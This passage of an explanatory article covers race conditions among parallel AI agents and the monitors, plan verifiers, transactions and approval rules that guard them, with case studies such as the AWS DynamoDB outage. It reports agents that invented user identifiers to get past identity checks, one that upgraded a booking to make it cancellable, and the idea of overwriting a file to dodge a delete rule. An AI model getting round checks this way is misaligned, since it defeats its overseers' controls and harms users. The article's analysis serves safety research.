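| A1, A2, B1, B2 | A finds copy 2 and deletes copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| Any of the four bad orders | A finds copy 2 and deletes copy 1 | Nothing |
| B1, B2, A1, A2 | A finds copy 2 missing and deletes nothing | Copy 1 |

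To agent A's monitor, the first safe order looks exactly like the four bad ones, so if it allows A's deletion in the safe order, it must also allow it in the bad ones. Blocking A every time would protect the data, but then A could never do its job. Adding a separate monitor for agent B doesn't help, because it has the same problem with the copies swapped.

A monitor that sees both agents' calls can enforce the invariant by refusing to approve the deletion of one copy once it has approved the deletion of the other. It has to decide on one request at a time and record each approval before considering the next. Otherwise it could approve both deletions before recording either.

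Seeing B's calls is much less useful if the monitor can't block them. Suppose B has found copy 1 but has not yet deleted copy 2. The monitor must then refuse to let A delete copy 1, because it can't stop B from deleting copy 2. It must also refuse for as long as the expiry rule might remove copy 2.

### How Soteria verifies a plan

Soteria combines a check on the plan with a check on each call. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, begin by turning a written policy into logical rules about tool calls. One airline rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. In slightly simplified form:

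∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c′*: NoFlown. *c′* ≺ *c* and *c′*.id = *c*.id and *c′*.result = true

For every cancellation *c*, there must be an earlier check *c′* (*c′* ≺ *c*) of the same reservation that returned "true". A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers compared them with the policy and corrected them. This took a few hours for each set of tasks.

The agent then writes its plan as a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of the work. Each connection between stages can include a tool call and a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the agent can take that connection. In a cancellation plan, the agent might look up the reservation, check that no flight has been flown, and work out how long ago the customer booked. If the booking is at most 24 hours old, the agent cancels it. Otherwise, in this simple version, it refuses the request.

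Before the agent calls any tool, a program called Dafny tries to prove three things:

- The inputs to every call meet its tool's precondition.
- The plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end point.
- Every path through the plan obeys every policy rule.

To do this, Soteria attaches a formula Σ to each stage. The formula describes all the values that the plan's variables could have there. Following a connection adds its guard and whatever the tool promises about its result. If several connections lead to the same stage, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". For a call with guard *g* and precondition *P*, Dafny must prove that

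Σ and *g* imply *P*.

For the policy rules, the proof also keeps an imaginary log of calls, numbered in order. If the plan omits the check for flown flights, the log for one path ends with a cancellation that has no check before it. Dafny reports the failure, and the planner uses the error message to try again, up to eight times in the main tests. If no version passes, Soteria uses the one that came closest.

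Plans can also use *sub-plans* for standard procedures, such as issuing a refund. Each has a *contract* that gives the condition it needs at the start and the condition it guarantees at the end. Dafny verifies the sub-plan once, and the larger plan then relies only on its contract. This makes verification easier, but the contract doesn't cover what the sub-plan relies on while it runs or what it changes along the way, so two verified sub-plans could interfere if they ran at the same time. Rely and guarantee conditions and summary information both include these details because parallel work depends on them.

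In the main version of Soteria, the plan guides the agent, but the agent does not have to follow it. A runtime monitor adds each proposed call to the log of completed calls and blocks the call if the longer log would break a rule. It then shows the agent the plan's remaining steps. After each call, the monitor also checks the tool's result against the contract and stops the run if they do not match. A stricter version permits only the calls that the plan allows at its current stage.

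Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor that can only block calls can't make an agent take that action. Verifying the plan at least ensures that every successful path includes the required step, and Soteria checks for it again at the end of the task.

### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. Fifty were airline tasks, 114 were retail tasks and 43 came from Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks. The Toolathlon tasks they used mostly involved files and documents. They compared Soteria with the unguarded models and three existing guardrails. An agent succeeded only if it completed the task without breaking any rule.

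| Model | Airline: best rival / Soteria | Retail: best rival / Soteria | Toolathlon: best rival / Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% / 60% | 20% / 35% | 2% / 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% / 62% | 39% / 46% | 2% / 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% / 70% | 32% / 56% | 5% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% / 88% | 47% / 90% | 12% / 19% |

With Soteria, no agent broke a rule on any task. The other methods avoided violations on at most 93% of tasks. But Soteria's monitor blocks the same calls that He and colleagues count as violations, so its perfect score largely follows from its design. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Soteria's higher success rates are better evidence that it helps, because blocking calls doesn't by itself complete a task.

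In one case, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation and never checked whether the passenger had already flown. The benchmark's scoring gave the agent full credit because the reservation ended up cancelled as expected.

The gains were less clear in a repeat test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, which used three planning attempts instead of eight and ran each method five times. Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks on average, and AgentSpec, a monitor that checks rules without a verified plan, on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also cost more on conversational tasks because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents for the unguarded model.

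The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks to find out which ones mattered. Conformance is the share of tasks with no rule violation.

| System | Conformance: GPT-5.4-mini / Gemini 3 Flash | Success: GPT-5.4-mini / Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% / 54% | 44% / 32% |
| With verification added | 80% / 56% | 46% / 32% |
| With sub-plans added | 80% / 58% | 50% / 38% |
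| With the monitor added | 100% / 100% | 60% / 62% |

Plan verification alone made little difference. Across 50 tasks, it prevented violations in three more tasks on one model and one more on the other, which could easily be chance. With sub-plans available, 65 of the 68 plans that GPT-5.4-mini wrote passed verification. Yet without the monitor, the agent still broke a rule in a fifth of the tasks, so it must often have departed from a verified plan. Newer models may follow their plans more closely, but an overseer who checks only the plan cannot tell whether they do.

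### Where Soteria's rules miss a change

All these tests used one agent at a time, so they don't show how Soteria performs when agents work in parallel. But its rules can be applied to the two-copies example. A natural rule for agent A is

∀*c*: Delete1. ∃*c′*: Check2. *c′* ≺ *c* and *c′*.result = "copy 2 exists"

and agent B's rule is the same with the copies swapped. Suppose one monitor sees both agents' calls in the order A1, B1, A2, B2. A's deletion follows a check that found copy 2, and B's deletion follows a check that found copy 1. Both rules hold, so the monitor approves every call and the company loses its data. Here the monitor sees everything the agents do, and the fault is in the rules. They require a check before the deletion but don't require its result to be true still.

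The airline rule has the same weakness even with one agent. Suppose the agent checks a reservation in the morning and finds that no flight has been flown, so the check returns "true". The first flight then departs, and a second check returns "false". The rule still permits a cancellation because the log contains the earlier "true". Requiring the latest check to have succeeded would fix this case, but it wouldn't help if the agent never made the second check.

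Plan verification can't find the problem either. Dafny's formula describes the plan's variables, and the variable that stores a check's result doesn't change when the reservation does. In the same way, *m* in the split version of the clean-up step stays true after copy 2 is gone.

Soteria's logic can express a better rule for the clean-up agents, that the log never contains both deletions. The monitor would then block the second deletion if the first was already in the log. But the monitor logs a call only after the tool returns a result. If B proposes its deletion while A's is still running, the monitor checks it against a log that doesn't yet include A's. To block B's deletion in that case, the monitor would have to handle calls one at a time or log each approval immediately. Neither change would cover deletions made by the expiry rule, which never appear in the log.

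The wider research has the same gap. Dantas and colleagues found only single-agent tests of AgentSpec. They also explain why verifying several agents is harder. Standard model checking of a single agent's model takes time that grows as a fixed power of the model's size. When several agents' models run together, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe makes it intractable in the worst case.

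### When agents work around a blocked call

An agent whose call is blocked may correct its mistake, give up, or look for another way to do the same thing. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied this on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks. Their system intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Most unsafe completions occurred because agents invented user identifiers to get past a required identity check.

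Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study result in their review, but they rate its certainty as "Very Low", the lowest rating on GRADE, a scale from medical research. The rating means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The result comes from one benchmark and has no confidence intervals. Sah and colleagues also used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which might have completed few tasks safely even if nothing had blocked them, so the 5% figure doesn't show how much harm the blocking did.

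Stronger models did much better in the Soteria tests, which used a later version of the same benchmark. Without guardrails, they completed 20% to 52% of the airline and retail tasks with no violation, depending on the model and task type. With Soteria, they completed 35% to 90%. Dantas and colleagues describe another system, Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's conformance from 84% to 100% and its task completion from 66% to 71%. Both systems help the agent find an acceptable next step, which may be why blocking didn't reduce success.

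The review also found that mistakes in the rules can undermine a check on a plan. When GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, 96.1% of the results were valid in form but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current models probably do better than these older ones, but a proof based on a wrong rule still gives false assurance. Only one person selected the studies for the review, and a later search found 11 relevant ones that it had missed.

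The agents that invented identifiers got around a rule by changing what they put into a call. Similarly, a clean-up agent that isn't allowed to delete a file might overwrite it with an empty one. A rule against using the delete tool wouldn't prevent this, but a check on the resulting state of the storage could detect it.

### Checking everything a task is about to change

Cordon waits until a task's effects are ready and then checks them together. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating a service failure. It reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note, and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each call is reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the key. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key could miss it if the summary has changed the key's form.

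Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. It applies file changes to a private view of the workspace. The agent can see them there, but they don't affect the real files.
2. It puts messages and other outside actions in an *outbox* without sending them.
3. It records which results the agent used to produce each later result, change or message. In the example, this record links the log files to the summary and the summary to the message.
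4. At the end, it checks all the changes, pending messages, permissions and links together.
5. If everything passes, it applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards them, or it asks a person to approve a particular action.

Schneider's result means that Cordon can't enforce secrecy exactly by examining one run. Instead, it blocks any message that is linked to secret data and is going to an unauthorised destination. This may stop some harmless messages, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a full proof of secrecy.

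Cordon was tested on 45 risky workflows, each pairing one of nine existing kinds of defence with one of five kinds of risk. Without any defence, the harmful effect went through every time. Versions of the existing defences stopped it in 14 workflows, detected it too late in five, and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added data to a sensitive login configuration file. The request gave no sign of this, but the change was visible in Cordon's private view before it reached the real file.

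The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how it handles unfamiliar risks. The comparison does show that it helps to see a command's actual effects before they become permanent. Cordon also didn't obviously make agents worse at ordinary tasks. They scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on part of τ-bench, and 100% either way on part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

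In each of 15 trials, the agent took a bad step, Cordon reversed it, and a test confirmed that the task could continue. Two ordinary ways of restoring files with Git failed every time because they left other changes behind, and a more thorough method succeeded in 12 of the 15.

Whether Cordon would protect the two copies depends on how the overseer divides the work. Suppose each clean-up agent has its own transaction. A's private view still contains copy 2, and B's still contains copy 1, so both tasks pass a rule that at least one copy must remain. Atomix checks that the data a task read hasn't changed, but none of Cordon's nine conditions for a commit requires this, so both deletions could go ahead. The experiments never ran two transactions at once, so they don't show whether Cordon's file locks would prevent this.

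If both agents work within one transaction, Cordon can check both pending deletions before either happens. A rule that one copy must remain would then stop the commit, whatever order the agents worked in. However, nothing takes effect until every part of the plan has finished, and one bad step can delay or cancel all the agents' work. The expiry rule doesn't go through Cordon, so it could also remove a copy between the final check and the commit.

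### The record afterwards

Some harm will get past every earlier check, so an overseer also needs a record that explains what happened. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a system that asks for permission before risky actions and records agents' actions as structured events that a person can later inspect or replay. They state that it offers no formal safety guarantee.

For parallel work, the record has to cover all the agents. In the clean-up example, A's log shows that A found copy 2 and deleted copy 1, as it would after a safe run. B's log looks just as normal. Together, the two logs show that both deletions succeeded, so the data must be gone. An auditor can work this out without knowing the order of the calls.

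Explaining less obvious failures requires more detail, such as which version of the data each agent read. In the cluster case described earlier, the final list of deployments included the faulty test release, but the agent that read the list dismissed it. A record of the version the other agent had copied would have shown where the bad image came from. Software can do part of this analysis. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* formally defines four faults that can occur when agents share data, including output based on data that has since changed. Dantas and colleagues mention its machine-verified detector as a step towards filling the gap in research on multiple agents.

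### What a person's approval covers

A person who approves a plan approves its goal, its steps and any conditions it states. If the plan says that two agents will work in parallel, the approval covers that too. But the approval doesn't show whether the agents' calls can interfere with each other, ensure that the facts behind the plan will stay true, or cover steps that an agent adds later.

Approving individual actions can be much more precise. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, covers this in its AI Security Verification Standard. The chapter *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* requires a person's approval before an agent does something privileged or irreversible, such as transferring money or deleting important data. At stricter levels, the approval request must show the action's complete details. The approval must apply only to those details,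 work only once, and expire after a set time. Cordon similarly limits each approval to one action, one destination and one period of time.

These limits prevent an agent from using permission to delete copy 1 for some other purpose. But suppose both clean-up actions need approval. One request reads, "Delete copy 1; copy 2 exists," and the other reads, "Delete copy 2; copy 1 exists." Both statements are true when the requests appear, so if two people each approve one, both approvals are valid and the company loses its data. One person who saw both requests might notice the conflict, but might also miss it among dozens of others.

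A short expiry time reduces the risk that an approval is out of date. If a relevant change happens once an hour on average, the simple model used earlier gives about a 15% chance of a change within ten minutes of the person's decision, and about 1.7% within one minute. A short expiry time doesn't help much when another agent is already waiting to make the change.

The OWASP chapter also requires systems to recheck an agent's authorization on every call, using current information about the user, the time and the level of risk. That would catch withdrawn permission. It wouldn't necessarily catch the loss of copy 2, which affects whether the deletion is safe but not whether the agent is authorized to make it. Approving the conditional deletion "Delete copy 1 if copy 2 still exists" would be better.

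### OWASP's requirement for concurrent agents

In early April 2026, the OWASP chapter's rules for groups of agents required separate memory and credentials for each agent, and monitoring for problems such as deadlock. But no rule covered agents that change the same data at the same time. In *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a contributor to the standard describes reporting this gap, and OWASP accepted a new requirement for atomic operations on shared data, so that another agent can't make a change between a check and the action that depends on it.

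The contributor illustrates the problem with a billing system. One agent pays refunds, and another freezes accounts when it suspects fraud.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The refund agent reads the account, which is not frozen |
| 80 ms | The fraud agent flags the account and begins to freeze it |
| 150 ms | The refund agent pays out $4,800 |
| 200 ms | The freeze takes effect |

Afterwards, the account is frozen and the log looks normal, but the money has gone to a thief. Someone checking only the final state would probably miss the loss.

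The new requirement would not prevent this payment, because the account is not yet frozen at 150 milliseconds and a payment conditional on "not frozen" would succeed. The run is also serializable, with the refund first. An atomic check would have helped if the freeze had taken effect after the refund agent's first check but before its payment, for example at 120 milliseconds.

To stop the payment in the original example, the fraud agent would have to make its warning visible at 80 milliseconds, before it finishes freezing the account. The refund would then have to depend on there being no warning as well as no freeze.

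## Records of failures in deployed systems

The refund example is an illustration, but Amazon has documented a real outage with a similar fault. An automated component, which was conventional software and not a language-model agent, checked a fact once and acted on it much later, and services that depended on Amazon's cloud failed for hours. Developers and researchers have published many records of agents' failures, but few include enough timing information to separate concurrency failures from other mistakes.

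### The Amazon outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of load balancers, machines that spread requests across many servers. AWS often changes the set of load balancers, so it uses software to keep the DNS records up to date.

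According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a Planner regularly wrote new plans that assigned load balancers to each of DynamoDB's endpoints (the names that programs look up). Three Enactors in different locations applied the plans independently, so that the system could survive the loss of one. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the endpoints one at a time, each in a transaction, and retried if another Enactor was updating the same endpoint.

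Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, two Enactors interfered with each other:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor 1 confirms that its plan is newer than the previous one and starts updating endpoints |
| 2 | Enactor 1 has to retry several updates and falls far behind |
| 3 | The Planner writes many newer plans |
| 4 | Enactor 2 takes one of the newer plans and quickly applies it to every endpoint |
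| 5 | Enactor 2 starts a clean-up process, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied |
| 6 | At about the same time, Enactor 1 reaches the main regional endpoint and replaces the newer plan with its old one |
| 7 | The clean-up process deletes the old plan, which removes every address for that endpoint |

New connections to DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region then failed. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 AM.

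### Why Amazon's checks missed the hazard

The system made three relevant checks, each at a different level:

| Check | What it covered | Why it didn't prevent the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Is this plan newer than the last one? | The whole plan, once, before the first update | The answer was correct in step 1 but out of date by step 6 |
| The transaction | One update to one endpoint | It gave the endpoint a complete plan, but the plan could be an old one |
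| Is this plan much older than the one just applied? | Each stored plan, during clean-up | The plan was old enough to delete, but an endpoint had just started using it |

A reviewer who read Enactor 1's plan would have had no reason to reject it, because it was the latest plan when the Enactor picked it up. Each endpoint update was an ordinary operation. The outage required both the overwrite and the deletion. The overwrite alone would have left the endpoint with an outdated list of addresses, many of which probably still worked, and the deletion alone would have removed a plan that nothing was using.

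Applying the plans one at a time would have been safe. If Enactor 1 had finished first, Enactor 2 would have replaced the old plan everywhere. If Enactor 2 had finished first, Enactor 1's check would have failed. The clean-up agents fail in the same way. AWS used transactions, but each covered only one endpoint, while the check covered the whole plan.

One repair would be to compare the plans inside each endpoint's transaction and apply the new plan only if its number is higher than the current one's. An endpoint's plan number could then never go down, so once Enactor 2 had applied plan *v* everywhere, every endpoint would have plan *v* or a later one, and the clean-up process could safely delete anything older. Enactor 1 would also have to give up on an outdated plan instead of retrying until every update succeeded. The condition here only has to concern the endpoint being updated, whereas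 in the two-copies example it has to concern the other copy.

AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race before turning them back on. It also promised further protections against applying incorrect plans. A rule that an endpoint must always have at least one address would help, because it would block step 7 however the system reached it.

### How the outage spread

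Other AWS systems took until the following afternoon to recover, and two of them had timing problems of their own. The software that manages the physical machines behind EC2, Amazon's server-rental service, holds a *lease* on each machine and must check in with it every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, there were so many leases to restore that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. The software kept working but made no progress, a kind of failure that a proof of a safety property does not rule out. It recovered after engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the managing machines.

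Later, a health-check system tested new servers before their network settings had fully reached them. It sometimes marked working servers as faulty and took them out of service, then restored them when they passed the next test. In response, AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which would reduce the damage even when events happen in an order nobody foresaw.

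AWS describes the original race as unlikely, because an Enactor normally finishes quickly. Language-model agents are slow even when nothing has gone wrong. A check made once at the start of a task may therefore fail more often with an agent than with conventional software.

### Earlier studies of concurrency bugs

The Amazon race involved two Enactors, and older research suggests that two parties are usually enough. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), Shan Lu and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs from four large open-source programs: MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Of these, 31 were deadlocks. Almost all the others (72 of 74, or 97%) broke one of two assumptions:

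- **Atomicity.** The programmer assumed that nothing could happen between certain steps.
- **Order.** The programmer assumed that one step would always come before another, but nothing enforced this.

Two threads were enough to trigger 101 of the 105 bugs. Fixing the order of at most four memory accesses triggered 97 of the 105 every time. The two-copies example fits this pattern, with two agents and four calls. An overseer could therefore learn a lot by testing agents in pairs and trying different orders for a few important calls, instead of running the whole team repeatedly and hoping for a bad order.

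A third of the 74 bugs involved more than one variable, much as the clean-up agents' failure involves two copies. A tool that monitors each variable separately can miss such bugs. The sample contains only bugs that developers had found and understood. Bugs that need five threads to occur are probably harder to diagnose, so they may be more common in practice than in this sample.

In *Feral Concurrency Control* (2015), Peter Bailis and colleagues examined 67 open-source web applications built with Ruby on Rails, a framework in which programmers can declare rules such as "every username is unique". The application enforces this rule by searching for the username and adding the new account if it finds no match. Two simultaneous requests for the same username can both find no match and both create an account. An agent that uses one tool to check and another to act has the same weakness.

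Programmers used these application-level checks more than 37 times as often as database transactions. Up to 86.9% of the uses were safe when requests ran in parallel, including many rules about a single record, such as a maximum length. The rest could let bad data through. These percentages are based on counts of places in the code, so they don't measure how often the applications stored bad data.

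### An audit of multi-agent traces

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known collection of failures in teams of language-model agents. The collection contains 1,642 traces from seven systems, which worked on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Human experts developed a list of 14 failure modes from an initial set of traces, and a language model then used the list to label the full collection.

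The most common failure was repeating a completed step (15.7% of failures), followed by actions that didn't match the agent's own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). Ignoring another agent's input accounted for only 1.9%. None of the 14 failure modes is defined as a race, and Cemri and colleagues describe parallel work in only one of the seven systems, HyperAgent.

Agents that take turns can still act on outdated information. For example, agent A might read a file, agent B change it on the next turn, and A then rely on the old version. An annotator could label this as ignoring B's input or as a mismatch between reasoning and action, depending on what A wrote. The labels therefore can't rule out concurrency failures, but they give little reason to think such failures were common.

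### Whether these were concurrency failures

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor coordination or communication are concurrency problems. In one of their examples, agent A reads a file and starts writing code that calls a function in that file. Agent B renames the function before A finishes, so A's code fails when it runs. In another, agent A announces a plan and agent B corrects it, but agent C starts work before the correction arrives.

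These are clear concurrency failures, because each agent acts reasonably given the information it has and a different order would avoid the problem. It is difficult to show that they explain the failures in existing benchmarks. Yang and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 87% for popular systems, but those rates include failures of every kind. They also report a 37.2% rate of premature submissions, which they attribute to missing synchronisation, and a 29.9% rate of failure to agree, which they attribute to conflicts between agents working at the same time.

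Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the last two figures in *Silo-Bench* but interpret them differently. They gave each agent in a team part of the input and asked every agent for the same overall answer, such as the largest number in a list. In 37.2% of the runs they analysed, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. In 29.9%, agents submitted different answers. In 28.6%, agents received all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

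The input never changed during a run, so facts about it could not become outdated. The agents acted in rounds, and each round's messages arrived at the start of the next. One agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. That decision was wrong given what the agent knew, and a program working alone would make the same mistake if it read 28 lines of a 100-line file and reported the total. The error still resembles the order violations in Lu's study, and forcing the agent to wait for the others might have helped, as Yang and colleagues suggest.

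The disagreements also look more like reasoning errors. In one run, 100 agents gave 12 different answers to a calculation with one correct result. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gathered enough information but couldn't combine it correctly.

If conflicting updates were the main cause, teams that communicated through shared files would probably have done worst. This was true for DeepSeek-V3.1, which succeeded in 31.5% of runs with shared files and 40.4% with messages sent to everyone. But for the other two models, teams using shared files did better than teams that messaged everyone and worse than teams that messaged individual agents. This comparison is only weak evidence, because working in rounds already limits how agents can interfere with each other.

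Yang and colleagues acknowledge that current evaluations can't distinguish failures caused by limited ability from those caused by concurrency. They recommend varying how much agents compete for the same data while keeping the task the same, which would be a much better test than relabeling old failures. Their theory fits the cluster anomaly described earlier, where researchers recorded each read and write. The Silo-Bench traces don't support it, and the Cemri traces are inconclusive.

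Changing when agents may act can give better evidence of why they fail. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in four simulated settings where each user had their own agent and the agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. Results were worse in all four than when one agent served everyone. In the food-order setting, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. Rerunning fixes some failures by chance, so the comparison suggests that acting too early caused part of the problem. For the shared budget, a designated leader and clear priorities helped, so timing probably wasn't the only problem there.

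### Merge conflicts between coding agents

Coding agents leave a large public record on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) report a merge-conflict rate of 41.7% between coding agents, which writers have used to argue that parallel agents need more coordination. The study covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding products, from December 2024 to July 2025. The researchers found pairs that were open at the same time in the same repository, chose one pair per repository, and used Git to test whether the two changes would merge.

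| | Both changes from the same product | Changes from different products |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all overlapping pairs | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Pairs tested | 601 | 115 |
| Pairs with a conflict | 119 (19.8%) | 48 (41.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 16.8% to 23.2% | 33.1% to 50.9% |

The 41.7% figure therefore applies to a rare situation, such as Cursor and Codex working on the same project. Two Codex sessions count as the same product, so 19.8% is the better starting point for a team of similar subagents.

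Even that figure may not describe agents that are supposed to work together. A pull request can stay open for weeks, so two agents with open requests may not have worked at the same time. Some pairs may also be rival attempts at the same task, of which the developer meant to keep only one. Such pairs could be especially common when a developer tries two products, which would raise the 41.7% figure without showing that agents from different companies coordinate badly. About 15% of the conflicts arose because both changes created the same file with different contents, as rival attempts often would.

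Larger teams of agents have more pairs that can conflict. If each pair had an independent 19.8% chance of conflict, a team of three agents, which has three pairs, would have a 48% chance of at least one conflict. A team of five has ten pairs and would have an 89% chance. Real conflicts aren't independent, and a lead agent can assign separate work, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the risk can rise from a modest rate per pair.

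Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tested pull requests one at a time against the main version of the code. Of 107,026 requests, 27.67% had a conflict, but the sample excluded every request that developers had already merged. Since a conflict makes merging harder, the rate for all requests was probably lower. The conflict rate was about 10% in the group of requests that typically changed two lines and nearly 30% in the group that typically changed 25.

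Xu and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on conflict because Git detects only overlapping text. That is correct for the pairs they tested, but text conflicts are also the less dangerous kind, because Git reports them and leaves someone to resolve them. The pricing-cache failure described earlier merged without warning, so a text-based conflict rate wouldn't include it.

### What developers advise for parallel subagents

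Developers' instructions mostly try to prevent agents from changing the same thing. Anthropic advises giving agent teammates different files or separate checkouts of the repository. OpenAI's guidance for Codex has recommended parallel agents mainly for reading tasks, such as exploring code, and more caution when several agents edit code at once. Anthropic also found that agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a defined request and result, but have more trouble working as long-lived equals.

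Osmani explains in *The Code Agent Orchestra* that Claude Code's agent teams have a shared task list, messages between agents, and file locking, which ordinary subagents lack. The task list can record dependencies between tasks. A lead agent could use this to run the two clean-up tasks one after the other, but only if it noticed that they depend on each other even though they change different files.

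Telling agents how to divide the work doesn't ensure that they follow the division. In *Claim Plane and Pre-Write Admission Control*, Vaughan points out that a Codex subagent can edit any file in its own checkout, including files outside its assigned task. Vaughan suggests telling each agent which folders it owns, and letting agent 2 read shared configuration files that only agent 1 may edit. Agent 2 can still rely on a setting that agent 1 is about to change, as it can with other ways of separating writes.

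Under a proposed system called Claim Plane, agents declare their intended changes, and the facts those changes depend on, before they edit anything. The system makes overlapping changes wait and notifies an agent if another change affects something that agent declared. This resembles a rely condition, but the agent has to know in advance what it relies on. Vaughan reports that in a test with six pairs of agents, all six pairs finished without conflict when they had to declare everything at the start. When they could extend their declarations during the work, three pairs ran in parallel, and two failures occurred because an agent tried to change a file it hadn't declared. The test is too small to show how well the method works, but it illustrates how hard it is to predict an agent's edits.

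### How larger teams shared their work

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes first-hand how a team's division of work broke down. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.

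Claiming tasks worked while there were many separate faults to fix. When the agents began compiling Linux, they all ran into the same fault, fixed it separately, and overwrote one another's changes. The claims stopped agents from choosing the same named task, but separate tasks could still lead to the same code. Carlini then compiled most of Linux with an established compiler and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so that different agents found different faults.

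Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents, which proved Fermat's Last Theorem, had a task that was easier to divide. Martin and colleagues gave it 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An earlier project had used a special platform to track which statements depended on which others, because agents without it lost track of the work. The new team had only general tools:

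- Each agent's machine had no internet access, and each agent had its own branch of the code.
- Agents submitted finished proofs to a shared main branch, where an automatic grader checked them.
- The shared database, which ran on PostgreSQL, also held the agents' notes.
- A gateway carried all communication between the machines and these shared systems.

The separate machines also kept runs from exhausting memory, disk space or processing power. On a single shared machine, these shortages forced more than half of the runs with 100 agents to stop or restart. A plan that lists only the statements to prove doesn't show that agents will compete for these resources.

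Martin and colleagues chose the database partly because its transactions handle many agents writing at once. An agent can safely claim a task with one conditional update that succeeds only if nobody else has claimed it. But whether a rule covering several records holds depends on the database's isolation level, as the TOKI tests showed. PostgreSQL's default level would let the clean-up agents delete both copies.

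In this project, a mistake in the database would usually waste time, for example by leading two agents to prove the same statement, but Lean would still reject any incorrect proof. The combined result is therefore unusually easy to check, and a correct proof stays correct whatever order the agents worked in. If a company asks agents to delete data or make payments, a final check would come after the damage. The run is good evidence that a large team can produce a checkable result with isolated machines and several layers of monitoring, but weak evidence about teams that take irreversible actions on shared systems.

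### Cause and frequency

A detailed record can establish how a failure happened. AWS could reconstruct the outage because it knew which plan each Enactor applied and when. But the outage had no single correct cause, because it needed all three of the delay, the one-time check and the deletion of old plans to occur. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about language-model agents. It asks several experts to explain the same failed run, and treats their different explanations as information instead of looking for a single correct label.

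Most agent records give less evidence of what went wrong. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, failed runs often finish without a clear error message, and language models given the same information can disagree about the cause. *MASIF* (2026) used a language model to look for implicit failures in 1,828 traces, including 1,048 from the Cemri collection. Two people checked 45 of the traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of those 21 were found independently by both people, so human reviewers miss many failures too.

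Replaying the recorded calls in a different order is a better test for a race condition. If the failure disappears when one agent finishes before the other starts, the order contributed to it. But a language model may choose different calls once it sees different results, so researchers would need to repeat each order several times. They would also need to know which version of the data each agent had read, and ordinary logs often leave this out.

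None of these collections can show how often parallel agents fail in normal use, because that requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which a failure could have happened. AWS reports one outage but not how many times the Enactors had applied plans safely. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures using only runs with incorrect results, so it can't show how often the same problems occur in successful runs. The comparison with successful runs matters because agents in Silo-Bench tried to verify their work in more than 95% of both successful and failed runs, so finding such a check in a failed run does little to explain the failure.

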